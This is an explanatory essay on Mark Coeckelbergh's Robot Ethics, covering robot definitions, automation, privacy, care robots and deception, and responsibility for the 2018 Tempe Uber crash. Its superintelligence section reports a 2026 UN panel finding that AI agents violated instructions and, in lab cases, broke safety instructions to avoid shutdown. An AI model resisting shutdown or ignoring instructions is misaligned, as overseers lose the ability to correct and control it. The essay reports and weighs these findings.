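# Mark Coeckelbergh's Robot Ethics (2022)

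## What is the book, and what does it mean by robot ethics?

Mark Coeckelbergh's *Robot Ethics* is a short introduction, for general readers, to the moral questions that robots raise. Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher and professor of philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna. MIT Press published the book on 6 September 2022 in its Essential Knowledge series, which already included his *AI Ethics* (2020). After an introduction, chapters 2 to 7 each cover one kind of robot: industrial robots, robot companions in the home, care robots, self-driving cars, androids (robots that look human) and military drones. Chapter 8 is about what people learn about themselves from thinking about robots, and it ends by treating robot ethics as part of environmental ethics. Coeckelbergh lists Spanish, Chinese and Japanese translations, all from 2024, and a forthcoming Korean one.

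### What counts as a robot

Coeckelbergh begins with the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central artificial intelligence decides that restricting people, and killing some of them, will secure humanity's survival. In *La ética de los robots* (2024), Lucas Álvarez Canga's Spanish translation of the book, he asks whether robot ethics should be about such scenarios and answers that robots are already here and have little in common with the ones in films. Many are industrial machines. Some are social robots, which engineers design to interact with people in ways familiar from dealing with other people or pets. The fears that suit these robots are fairly ordinary, such as losing a job to one, mistaking one for a person, or having an accident in a driverless taxi.

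It is hard to say which machines count as robots. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defines a robot as an autonomous machine that senses its surroundings, computes in order to make decisions, and acts in the real world. Coeckelbergh asks whether this makes a thermostat, a dishwasher or an autopilot a robot (p. 14 of the Spanish edition). A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on, so it arguably meets the whole definition, yet hardly anyone would call it a robot. Adding conditions creates other problems. For example, requiring a robot to be able to travel would exclude an arm bolted to a factory floor. The philosopher Patrick Lin and his colleagues suggest that a robot, unlike a computer, can influence the world directly, but Coeckelbergh asks why a "bot", an agent that consists only of software, has a less direct influence.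 As a working boundary, the book deals with robots that have hardware, mostly those with a good deal of intelligence, autonomy and interactivity, but leaves room for simpler ones.

Coeckelbergh thinks definitions of robots are necessary because people need to know what they are discussing. But he thinks they are insufficient, because a definition of the hardware leaves out what a robot means to the people around it. For example, a robot is more than a machine to a family that names it and treats it as a pet. Designers also bring their own assumptions, influenced by the same films everyone else has seen, and a robot for old people may reflect a view of them as children. Coeckelbergh concludes that anyone who defines robots is already doing some robot ethics, because a definition involves views about human beings and how they should live.

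It is hard to dispute that users give robots meanings that engineers never specified. Coeckelbergh also makes the stronger claim that what a robot "is" depends on how people talk about it and to it. That claim needs a separate argument, which he gives in his relational approach to moral status.

A computer scientist who reviewed the book complained that its scope is too broad. If everything from drones to connected appliances counts as a robot, faults of engineering or business practice start to look like problems of robotics. Some people would call a dishwasher a robot if its owner ran it from a phone and a machine-learning program chose when it washed, while others would not. But its security holes are those of any device on the internet, and calling it a robot does not explain them. The complaint is strong where the problem would exist without a robot, as with recording what people say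 in their kitchens, which a smart speaker that cannot move also does. It is weaker where the robot's body matters, as when a machine lifts a patient or runs over a pedestrian. Coeckelbergh could have used that difference to sort his cases, but this is harder for him because he refuses to rely much on definitions.

### Three meanings of robot ethics

The phrase "robot ethics" is ambiguous. Coeckelbergh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who separates the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people should treat robots (p. 18 of the Spanish edition). A household robot can raise all three kinds of question. The first kind, often called "machine ethics", includes whether the robot's software should contain rules for refusing a dangerous order. The second includes whether a company should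 sell the robot for use with small children, and whether the company shares the blame if a child comes to harm. The third includes whether it is wrong for a child to kick the robot every evening and, if so, whom it wrongs.

Coeckelbergh warns readers against confusing Asaro's three meanings of robot ethics. Popular writers often assume that robot ethics means giving robots morals, but under the other two meanings only humans need morals.

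Two further terms are important in the later chapters. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, so that others owe it something. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet an agent. Coeckelbergh discusses whether a robot could be an agent in chapter 5 and whether it could be a patient in chapter 6.

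### Why the book starts from uses

Coeckelbergh starts from the questions that come up when people use a technology, and brings in a moral theory when a question calls for it (pp. 19–20 of the Spanish edition). He has no chapters named after the standard families of moral theory, which are deontology (judging acts by duties), consequentialism (by results) and virtue ethics (by character). He mentions consequentialism as an example in chapter 5 and virtue ethics in chapter 6. Many textbooks of applied ethics set out the theories first and then apply them to cases. Keith Abney, another writer on robot ethics, does roughly this, beginning with what morality, rights and duties are and what makes someone a person.

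This order changes which questions Coeckelbergh asks. A theory of right action usually considers one person facing one choice. Coeckelbergh says that he does not want the ethics of the individual as his default, and his first chapter on a kind of robot, about factories, concerns the effects of automation on whole societies. The drawback is that he gives no general rule for cases in which ethical considerations conflict. Yoldi López (2024), in her review *La ética de los robots*, calls the book a compendium of ethical theories in its own way, and quotes a passage in which results, duties and character all count against mistreating androids. Readers don't need to rank the three there because they agree, but they may conflict when a care robot makes a patient happier by misleading her, and readers then have to weigh them for themselves.

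### Two aims and a mirror

Coeckelbergh states two aims. The first is practical, to help people understand and deal with the moral problems of actual robots while engineers are still developing them. Once a technology has spread, he argues, it may be too late to prevent unwanted effects. The second aim, which he considers no less important, is for robot ethics to contribute to philosophy, especially to thinking about human beings.

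Coeckelbergh compares robots to mirrors. He first called the book *Robotic Mirrors*, and he writes that robots show us "the often beautiful, but also darker, parts" of human beings (translated from p. 23 of the Spanish edition). Scientists already build robots to test their models of people and other living things, and he thinks philosophers can use robots in a similar way. For example, someone who asks whether a robot can be a nurse soon has to say what good care is, and the answer will apply to human nurses too. Yoldi López finds that most chapters move from robots to broader questions in this way, from factory robots to the organisation of work under capitalism, and from drones to war in general.

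A robot is an imperfect mirror of humanity, because its makers choose what to copy. Barrow (2023), in his review *Robot Ethics*, remarks that an internet search for pictures of robots brings up many white male figures, which are a poor likeness of people in general. He takes Coeckelbergh to mean that people compare themselves with robots when they try to say what humans are. On that reading, we can still learn something from the pictures, but mainly about the people who design and draw robots.

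### The place of superintelligence

Since the book is about robots in use now or soon, Coeckelbergh says little about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, or artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. He thinks debates about them often draw attention away from real and near-term problems (p. 21 of the Spanish edition). He fully accepts that these debates can serve the philosophical aim, so he discusses superintelligence in the last chapter. His earlier book *AI Ethics* covered the subject in its second chapter, "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse", with much the same attitude. In Criado and Coeckelbergh's *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?* (2023), a printed conversation about *AI Ethics*, he says that he wanted to oppose people who think superintelligence will define the future, and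 to discuss the AI already in daily life.

This is a judgement about priorities. Coeckelbergh calls superintelligence hypothetical, but in the introduction he does not argue that nobody could build it or that it would be harmless. The title of his 2014 opinion article for WIRED separates the possibility of catastrophe from the question of what matters most: "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem".

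*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs and assesses this kind of reasoning as the "Distraction Argument". Coeckelbergh's version seems to need two premises. The first is that talk of superintelligence takes attention from present harms. This is a factual claim, but the introduction offers it as an opinion, without evidence. The second is that present harms deserve the attention more, which depends partly on what is possible and when. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years will rank the priorities differently from someone who expects it in two centuries or never, even if both care equally about children and care homes.

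The facts behind the ordering changed between 2022 and 2026. In July, a panel of forty experts wrote in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also reported growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, and laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. ABC Color's *La ONU pide esfuerzo internacional antes de que la IA más avanzada* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in September for a large international effort to agree on safeguards because the most advanced systems might become too powerful to control.

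By Coeckelbergh's own test, part of what he set aside in 2022, loss of control, is now a real and near-term problem. This is a limited criticism of *Robot Ethics*, since many of the agents in question are software without a body, which he excluded from the book for a different reason. Still, the book's short treatment of loss of control is not a good guide to the subject's importance today.

Coeckelbergh is a member of the UN panel, but the report expresses a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point, so the sentence about control cannot simply be attributed to him. His own statements since joining in February 2026 keep his earlier ranking of the risks. In UNRIC's interview *Belgian philosopher*, he says the risk is "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over", and points to harms in education and to children, lonely people and people with mental health problems.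 He told Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like, without democratic control. In late September, in del Castillo's interview *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* (2026), he called for people to regain control from the "tech bros", not from AI. That contrast is probably too sharp, because if companies cannot reliably control their own agents, that is part of the reason for public control over the companies. Public control would not by itself supply the missing methods for controlling the agents.

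### From humanism to environmental ethics

Chapter 8 returns to the idea of robots as a mirror and criticizes how people use it. According to Barrow, Coeckelbergh observes that people usually define humans negatively, as whatever machines and animals are not. People who do this soon feel they have something to defend, especially in the West, where many believe that being human confers a special rank. They then insist that robots must remain tools and must not take human jobs. This humanist position turns the relation between people and robots into a contest.

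Coeckelbergh considers two ways out. Transhumanists, who want technology to carry humanity beyond its present limits, accept that humans are a kind of robot and that better ones will eventually replace them. Posthumanists give up the sharp line between human and machine, and welcome cooperation and hybrids of the two. Yoldi López thinks Coeckelbergh's exposition of posthumanism is brilliant, but Coeckelbergh himself finds both positions inadequate. Part of his reason is that fantasies about cyborgs and successors distract from urgent problems, in this case the state of the planet. He made the same objection to superintelligence at the start of the book.

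Coeckelbergh himself proposes treating robot ethics as an environmental ethics. Barrow distinguishes a weak and a strong demand in this proposal. The weak demand is that engineers make robots environmentally friendly. The strong demand is that people decide, in light of ecological sustainability, what robotics should be for, which robots to make and for what purpose, and whether to make any.

Barrow doubts that these are two demands, because designers who pursued the robots that sustainability calls for would end up making environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps they usually would, but a robot can be environmentally friendly without being one that sustainability calls for. A drilling robot that runs on solar power, contains only recycled metal, and opens new oil fields could satisfy the weak demand, but it plainly fails the strong one. Meeting the strong demand can also mean building no robot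 at all, which instructions about how to build robots cannot cover. The two demands are therefore distinct, although Barrow may well be right that Coeckelbergh should have distinguished them more explicitly.

The other objection is harder to answer. On page 207 of the English edition, Coeckelbergh asks "What kind of artificial creatures do we need", given the environmental predicament "we" are in. Barrow asks who "we" are. If "we" means human beings, the chapter keeps human needs at the centre despite promising to go beyond the human. One reply is that somebody has to ask the question, and only humans can. But this doesn't establish for whose sake they ask it, and the word "need" suggests that it is for their own.

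Coeckelbergh could draw a better reply from his conversation with Criado, where he criticises Western thought for separating humans so strictly from the rest of the world and stresses that people depend on one another and on their ecological surroundings. If that is right, Barrow's request to disentangle human goals from ecological ones repeats the separation that Coeckelbergh wants to overcome. But human and ecological goals can still conflict. A spraying robot might raise a poor region's harvest and wipe out its wild insects, and someone would still have to decide how much the insects count apart from their use to farmers. Without that decision, engineers can use the strong demand to work out what to ask, but often can't use it to settle what to build.

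### What the reviewers thought

The reviewers agree that the book is well written. Barrow calls it clear and engaging and recommends it to undergraduates and policymakers. Yoldi López praises its clarity and thinks it loses no rigour, and Ollé (2024), in *Robots como reflejos de humanidad*, sees a teacher's approach in every chapter. They differ a little on how well it keeps to realistic cases. Barrow likes its restraint about hypothetical ones, while the computer scientist who objected to the book's broad scope would have liked fewer post-apocalyptic scenarios and some examples of robots that had been introduced successfully.

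The most common reservation is that the book raises more questions than it answers. Ollé notes that Coeckelbergh has read enough to take sides but seldom does, and that he often moves on after recommending further discussion. The computer scientist advises readers who want solutions to look elsewhere. Barrow does not make this general complaint, but he objects to chapter 8 because he wants answers spelled out. This is a mild fault in an introduction, and Coeckelbergh does take a position on some matters, including that humans must answer for what robots do. Yoldi López says that Coeckelbergh points out many lines of argument without following them, and that readers will be all the more grateful when he carries one through, as he does in chapter 6 on the moral status of androids.

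## What does it say about robots at work, at home and in care?

### Work

Chapter 2, on industrial robots, moves from the safety of the people who work beside them to the way societies organise work. According to Barrow, Coeckelbergh discusses mental as well as physical safety. For example, a robot arm can crush a worker who steps into its path, and having to keep pace with the arm all day may harm a worker's mental health.

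Making a robot safe does not help the people it replaces. Ollé reports that Coeckelbergh expects people to lose jobs to automation, though people will still have to supervise the machines. He cites a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast that skills such as creativity, critical thinking and negotiation would keep or gain value (p. 41 of the Spanish edition). That forecast is less reassuring now that software can write a passable essay or argue a case.

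Someone who loses a job loses an income and often a source of purpose. Coeckelbergh discusses universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and what makes work meaningful. A basic income could replace a welder's wages but not his pride in a good weld, and it would not settle who should own the robots and profit from them.

People who keep their jobs can still lose the meaning of their work. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, takes this point from Marx. When managers divide work into small repeated tasks, workers lose the power to decide what the work is for. They become estranged from the work and its products, and in Marx's phrase each is "reduced to a machine". This can happen in a factory without robots, which helps explain why a chapter on robots discusses capitalism.

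The evidence only partly supports the worry that robots reduce the number of jobs. In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment, from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages, from 19 of those studies. Overall, they found a minimal effect on both. Published studies leaned towards negative results on wages, and after correcting for this, the wage effect was negligible. But they also found harm in particular settings, including the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations.

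An average effect on employment near zero is good evidence that the robots firms had installed by the time of these studies did not cause mass unemployment. That average can still include losses for some people and gains for others, and the losses appear in manufacturing, the subject of Coeckelbergh's chapter. The evidence therefore weakens the fear that work will run out more than it weakens his concern about fairness. Employment figures also can't show whether the remaining jobs are worth having.

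### Privacy at home

Chapter 3 is about robot companions in the home. To move around a house, a robot has to sense its surroundings. It may need a camera to find its owner and a microphone to hear orders, and it can follow someone into the bedroom, which a fixed camera can't. Its maker may store the recordings outside the home. Ollé concludes from the book that owning such a robot means handing over data and having less privacy.

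An old person with a robot at home may have more to fear from her family than from strangers. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, point out that the robot's data could let doctors or relatives interfere in her life more than before, for what they take to be her own good. Visitors may also be more careful about what they say. Both can happen even if no one steals the data or breaks a promise about it.

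Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, warn that a child or an older person who takes a robot for a friend may confide in it without realising who else could find out what they said, and that a company could use that information to sell them things. A robot's friendly manner therefore contributes to the privacy problem, and the next problem arises entirely from it.

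### The case against robots that seem to care

In a 2006 paper on the future of aged care, Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that people who feel loved by a robot mostly do so because they believe it has properties it lacks. They hold that being loved is good for a person, but merely believing that one is loved is not. They add that people have a duty to see the world as it is, and that failing to do so is a minor moral failure. Coeckelbergh has answered the paper several times.

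The supposed duty is the weaker part of their case because it falls on the user, and it is harsh to accuse someone with dementia of neglecting it. The claim about well-being doesn't depend on that duty. A man whose wife only pretends to love him is missing something, through no fault of his own, even if he never finds out.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, base their case on harm. They first argue that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. The viceroy butterfly fools birds because it looks like the monarch, which they avoid, though no one planned the resemblance. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, and some take the doll for a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed to it, though the toymakers never intended this. Robot makers who meant only to entertain may likewise have deceived people, and the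 Sharkeys think such makers share responsibility for the harm if they should have foreseen it.

The Sharkeys argue that this kind of deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. An old person might neglect other people for the robot, or her relatives might visit less because they think the robot meets her need for company. People might also trust a robot with decisions beyond its abilities. For example, a robot childminder might not be able to tell whether a child picking up scissors is starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster. The Sharkeys admit that the evidence on long-term effects in children is indirect, because it would be unethical to run the experiment.

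According to Yoldi López, the book presents the Sharkeys as finding the deceptive side of these machines unacceptable and wanting them withdrawn or used differently. In their 2020 paper, the Sharkeys take a milder view, accepting that some deceptions are harmless fun and that robot pets such as Paro, a furry mechanical seal for use in therapy, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people.

### The reply that users help create the illusion

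Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, divides the charge of deception into three claims and answers each.

- **The robots intend to deceive.** Coeckelbergh replies that a robot without consciousness has no intentions, and that its designers usually want only to make communication easy. He adds that most people accept some intentional deception for the good of young children or people with cognitive impairments. Nobody objects to films in which rabbits talk.
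- **Their emotions are not real.** He grants that they are artificial, but asks why this should matter to someone who enjoys the exchange. The demand that emotions express a true inner self is, he thinks, a modern Romantic ideal which many cultures have done without.
- **They pretend to be something they are not.** Here he relies on phenomenology, a tradition in philosophy that starts from how things appear in experience. The same robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call only one of these appearances real. He also finds it paternalistic for a philosopher to tell a contented user that her experience is an illusion.

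Coeckelbergh still advises designers to avoid provoking the charge if they want people to trust their robots. That is sensible, because his answer to the third claim is too weak to remove the charge. What a robot means to its owner may well vary with the setting. But if it seems to be watching over her, its ability to recognise a stroke does not depend on whether it is in a laboratory or a living room.

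Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, approaches the dispute through stage magic. In 1993 Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple, compared designers to magicians, who may create an illusion during the show provided they don't claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh finds this rule of honesty attractive but thinks it treats the audience as too passive, because an act needs spectators who help make its meaning. He argues that a robot's designer and its user likewise perform together, so they share responsibility for the performance, although neither fully controls it.

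The psychologist Sherry Turkle complained that machines offer only "performances of love". Coeckelbergh also uses the word "performance", but not as a criticism, since in his view human social life is a performance too. He would therefore ask whether a performance is good for the people in it, rather than what is real. For instance, people might accept stories of friendship with robots for adults but not for young children.

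The argument treats two ways of helping to create an illusion as if they were the same. A user can do it without noticing, as some people do when they grow attached to a robot vacuum cleaner, or she can play along knowingly, as people do at a magic show. Only a user who knows what is going on can be said to accept the illusion. Yoldi López describes the book's version as an illusion in which the user takes part consciously, so the defence works only if users know they are taking part in one.

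### A parent who insists that the robot is alive

The computer scientist who found the book's scope too broad reports an example of Coeckelbergh's that tests this. An elderly parent needs more care than her son or daughter has time to give, so the family gets a robot that looks and behaves like a human. Should they tell her it is a robot? If they do, what if she insists that it is alive?

By Tognazzini's rule, the family has behaved well, because it told her the truth. If her mind is sound, she may call the robot a friend only in the way people call a car stubborn. Her behaviour is a good test. If she still rings the doctor when her chest hurts, she knows well enough what the robot is, so Coeckelbergh's reply holds and correcting her would be meddling.

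If she has dementia, she may forget what the family told her, or never take it in, and then she can't recognise the performance as a performance. Her belief helps to create the illusion, but she hasn't agreed to take part in a show. In reply to Coeckelbergh, the Sharkeys accept that an audience with some knowledge of robots can enjoy the trick as a trick, but they think this is less likely for very young children and for older people with cognitive limitations. Coeckelbergh himself asks in the 2017 paper whether it is good for elderly people with limited cognitive ability to become involved in a performance of care, but he leaves the question open.

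His reply therefore fails in her case. The responsibility he wanted to share with the user goes back to the people who staged the performance, including the family. His complaint about paternalism also loses its force, because someone else has already decided for her that she should have the robot.

This doesn't mean the family must take the robot away or correct her every time. The engineer Matthias Scheutz suggested that the law should require robots to keep reminding users that they are machines. The Sharkeys doubt that this would prevent attachment, and they fear it would spoil the comfort some people get. Coeckelbergh's remark about deception for the good of impaired people gives the family a better defence than co-creation does, but only if they can show that the robot benefits her. They could show this for a robot seal that she strokes between visits. A humanoid bought because nobody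 had time to visit is harder to defend, because she would then be losing human company, which is the harm the Sharkeys fear most for her.

### What good care requires

Chapter 4 asks what good care is. Yoldi López says that Coeckelbergh answers with a "decalogue", or normative ideal. It is probably the list in the 2015 paper, which has ten criteria:

1. Good care tries to restore, maintain and improve people's health.
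2. It respects the principles of bioethics and professional codes.
3. It includes a significant amount of human contact.
4. It has psychological and relational sides as well as a physical one.
5. Relatives, friends and loved ones take a significant part in it.
6. Carers can find it meaningful, and not only a burden.
7. It takes practical skill with patients as well as medical knowledge.
8. Its organisers limit the division of labour, so that the other criteria remain possible.
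9. Money is not the main consideration in organising it.
10. The patient accepts some vulnerability and some dependence on others.

A machine that helps a nurse lift a patient can meet all ten. The nurse stays in the room, talks to the patient and uses her judgement, and her back no longer hurts. *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2010) had already called such help far less controversial than replacing human carers. If a robot does the whole job, the patient loses human contact, and no one is there to find the work meaningful or care how the patient feels. Coeckelbergh assumes that robots have no emotions and cannot really be concerned about anyone, and he puts the burden of proof on philosophers who disagree.

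Coeckelbergh objects to machines that *appear* as agents taking over care. He focuses on appearance because he thinks the experience of patients and carers, rather than an outside observer's description, should decide whether a task has been taken over. The objection does not apply to the robot seal Paro, because patients often treat it as something that needs their care.

The emphasis on appearance can lead us to miss a loss of human contact or to see one where there is none. Suppose a care home installs an automatic washing cabin and dismisses the staff who used to wash the residents. The cabin looks like a large shower, so nobody sees it as an agent, yet the residents have lost the contact. A confused patient, on the other hand, might take a lifting machine for a nurse while the real nurse stands next to it. The third criterion gives the right answer in both cases, which suggests that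 the amount of human contact matters more than what the machine looks like.

Coeckelbergh knows that much care without robots also fails his standard. In 2010 he warned that setting the standards too high would force us to reject many existing low-tech practices. In 2015 he turned this warning into a criticism of those practices, again drawing on Marx. A nurse with a strict timetable and one small task for each patient already works like part of a machine, and replacing her with a robot would complete a process that managers began long ago. The criticism is fair, but a patient whose real alternative is ten minutes a day with a hurried stranger may reasonably compare the robot with that.

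The tenth criterion is the most doubtful. Coeckelbergh thinks that people who prefer a machine to human help, in order to stay independent, deny the social side of their being. But a woman who would rather have a machine than her son help her on the toilet need not be denying it, since she may want to keep his visits for conversation.

Salvini (2025), in *Considerazioni etiche sulle relazioni di cura mediate dai robot*, reviews the current literature on social robots in care to identify the risks and benefits of letting a robot mediate between the people involved. As an ethical inquiry rather than a trial, it cannot establish whether patients do better with such robots. Coeckelbergh has not moved towards replacing human carers with robots. His list of journal articles includes *Why Care Practices Should Prioritize Living Beings Over AI* (2025), written with eight colleagues.

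### Freedom, and who decides

Ollé notes Coeckelbergh's concern about care robots that only save money, with no clear benefit to the patient. Coeckelbergh's remedy in the book is responsible research and innovation, which requires developers to consider ethics from the start. Designers would consult nurses and patients while the plan is still easy to change, for example before deciding whether a robot needs a camera or should tell people that it loves them. Yoldi López adds that Coeckelbergh wants everyone involved in making and using robots to be heard, and engineering students to learn ethics.

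Two years after the book, Pareto and Coeckelbergh questioned this remedy. They call such approaches well-intended but think the emphasis on participation may shield innovation from political criticism. For example, a company can consult residents about a robot's voice without asking whether the home should buy robots or hire staff.

They argue in their paper that most of the ethical literature on assistive robots treats freedom too narrowly, as a matter of whether a robot interferes with its user or manipulates her choices. They add the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. In the same way, relatives who can look through a robot's recordings at any time have power over an old woman even if they never use it.

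They also ask what people can actually choose to do. In their example, robots in a care home help disabled residents to dress. If residents must use the robot every day to suit the home's timetable, it hasn't made them freer, even though they get dressed. Consent doesn't always help either, since someone may accept a robot only because they think it is better than nothing. This is in some tension with the tenth criterion. On the 2024 view, a resident who must accept dependence on others should also have a say in whom or what she depends on.

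The Sharkeys propose a stricter check than consultation. Makers and sellers would bear the burden of proof, as with medicines, and robots could be prohibited in sensitive uses, such as the care of vulnerable older people, until there is convincing evidence of benefit. That would protect the parent with dementia better than a design workshop would, but makers would need a way to measure the harm. One team of roboticists ran a long-term study of whether a robot's artificial emotions deceived older adults or made them attached to it, and concluded that adequate tools for judging the ethical impact do not yet exist. The participants described themselves as healthy, so even a clear result would not have covered the people for whom the reply about shared illusions fails.

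## Who is responsible when a self-driving car or a drone kills?

In chapters 5 (on self-driving cars) and 7 (on military drones) of *Robot Ethics*, Coeckelbergh considers who is responsible for a death that a machine helped cause. Yoldi López thinks responsibility is central to the whole book. Coeckelbergh first raises it in the introduction with the example of *Frankenstein*, in which the inventor abandons his creature. Coeckelbergh asks whether people who build and sell robots may likewise leave users and society to deal with the results (p. 22 of the Spanish edition).

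### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person is responsible for an act only if she has control over it and knows what she is doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge.

Automation makes control harder because machines often act faster than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) gives the example of a missile-defence system that works automatically because a human decision would come too late. Airline pilots can in principle intervene when an autopilot fails, but they don't always have time. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for being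 held responsible. He was thinking of machines that learn, because nobody may have enough control over what they later do.

People may also lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using, an item Coeckelbergh says philosophers often overlook. A judge who relies on a program to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend may not know how it reached its prediction, and in that sense she doesn't fully know what she is doing when she passes sentence. With machine learning, even the developers often can't explain a particular result. They also may not know how their software will be used, since the police can adopt face-recognition software written for hospitals.

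### Many hands, and someone to answer to

In the 2019 paper, Coeckelbergh assumes, without arguing for it, that machines cannot be responsible because they lack freedom and consciousness. That leaves humans responsible, but usually many of them are involved. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things". For example, a faulty sensor can feed bad data to sound software, making it unclear whether "the AI" caused the accident.

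Distributed responsibility is meant to close the gap by holding everyone who designs, sells, regulates or uses a technology partly responsible. Coeckelbergh accepts this but points out that it doesn't settle how large each share is. The shares may be unequal, and everyone involved has a reason to play down their own. Investigators also need to know who did what and when, which they may never find out if nobody kept records.

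Coeckelbergh adds that someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible *to* the people it affects, who can fairly ask her why she did it. This is a second reason to want AI systems that people can explain, in addition to users' need to know what they are doing. He thinks a human being has to give the answer, with the system transparent enough to help her. She needs to explain only what matters to the person asking, not every cause. Where machines always decide too fast for anyone to ask why in time, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

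### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Coeckelbergh uses the crash as an example of the problem of many hands and repeats an early account that the software classified her as a false positive.

A month after his paper appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described a different failure in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her at various points as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake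 hard if doing so could only soften a crash, not prevent it, which left hard braking to the safety driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Could brake or steer throughout, and would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash | Knew that she had to watch the road, but did not see Herzberg in time |
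| Developers | None during the drive, but had decided what the system would do in an emergency | Knew that the system was unfinished and expected failures |
| Uber | Decided how many people sat in the car, and switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests | Could review video of its drivers but rarely did |
| Arizona | Could have demanded a safety plan before allowing tests | Had no approval process that would have told it about the risks |

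In the last second before the crash, nobody had both the knowledge and the control needed to save Herzberg. There seems to be a responsibility gap if we consider only that second, but it mostly disappears when we include the preceding months. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division.

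The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, but its evidence supports a fairly clear judgement. The driver was at fault, since watching the road was her job. Uber was probably more at fault, because it made one person's attention the last safeguard and did little to check that she was watching the road. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works, so Uber should have expected it. Arizona bears a smaller share of the blame, and the developers' share depends on how much say they had in the testing.

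Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The crash also gives some support to both sides of a dispute about explainability. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who thinks that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps. The paper replies that they will often help. Herzberg's family might well ask why only one person was in the car and why nobody checked the videos, and they could not learn this from even a perfectly transparent algorithm. But investigators were able to use the car's second-by-second data to establish what had gone wrong with the software.

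### Who pays

The law can make someone pay without deciding who was to blame. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to identify the faulty code or the engineer who wrote it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

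Under the act, a car is driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. The Tempe car needed monitoring, so this rule would not have covered it on a British road, and Herzberg's family would have had to rely on the ordinary law of negligence. Another act, from 2024, provides for an authorised company to be responsible for how a self-driving car behaves, and for the person in the driving seat to be protected from prosecution over it.

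*Owning Decisions* distinguishes accountability, the practice of blaming or punishing people, from other kinds of responsibility, and notes that blame usually requires knowledge and control. An insurer's duty to pay requires neither, so under the 2018 act an insurer may have to compensate a victim even when a learning system does something no careful person could have foreseen. But the act can't make anyone blameworthy for what the system did.

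### Could the machine be responsible?

Coeckelbergh writes that under present circumstances "it would be highly irresponsible not to hold humans responsible" for what robots do (translated from p. 110 of the Spanish edition). Ollé also quotes him as saying that we should concentrate on the ethics of humans instead of trying to develop moral machines (p. 96). She reports his suggestion that regulation could allow only robots and autonomous systems that meet the conditions for responsibility. Before selling a machine, a firm would then have to show that some human will have enough control and knowledge to answer for it.

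This is a good way to prevent gaps, but it depends on what counts as "enough". Nobody can fully predict a system that learns, so a strict regulator might ban cars that would kill fewer people than human drivers do. A lax one might approve a car like Uber's because somebody was sitting behind the wheel.

Other philosophers think machines can be moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an agent does not need a mind to be a source of moral good or evil. It only needs to interact with its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting, and be able to revise the rules by which it acts. But they separated this kind of agency from responsibility, so their argument does not show that we should blame a self-driving car for a death.

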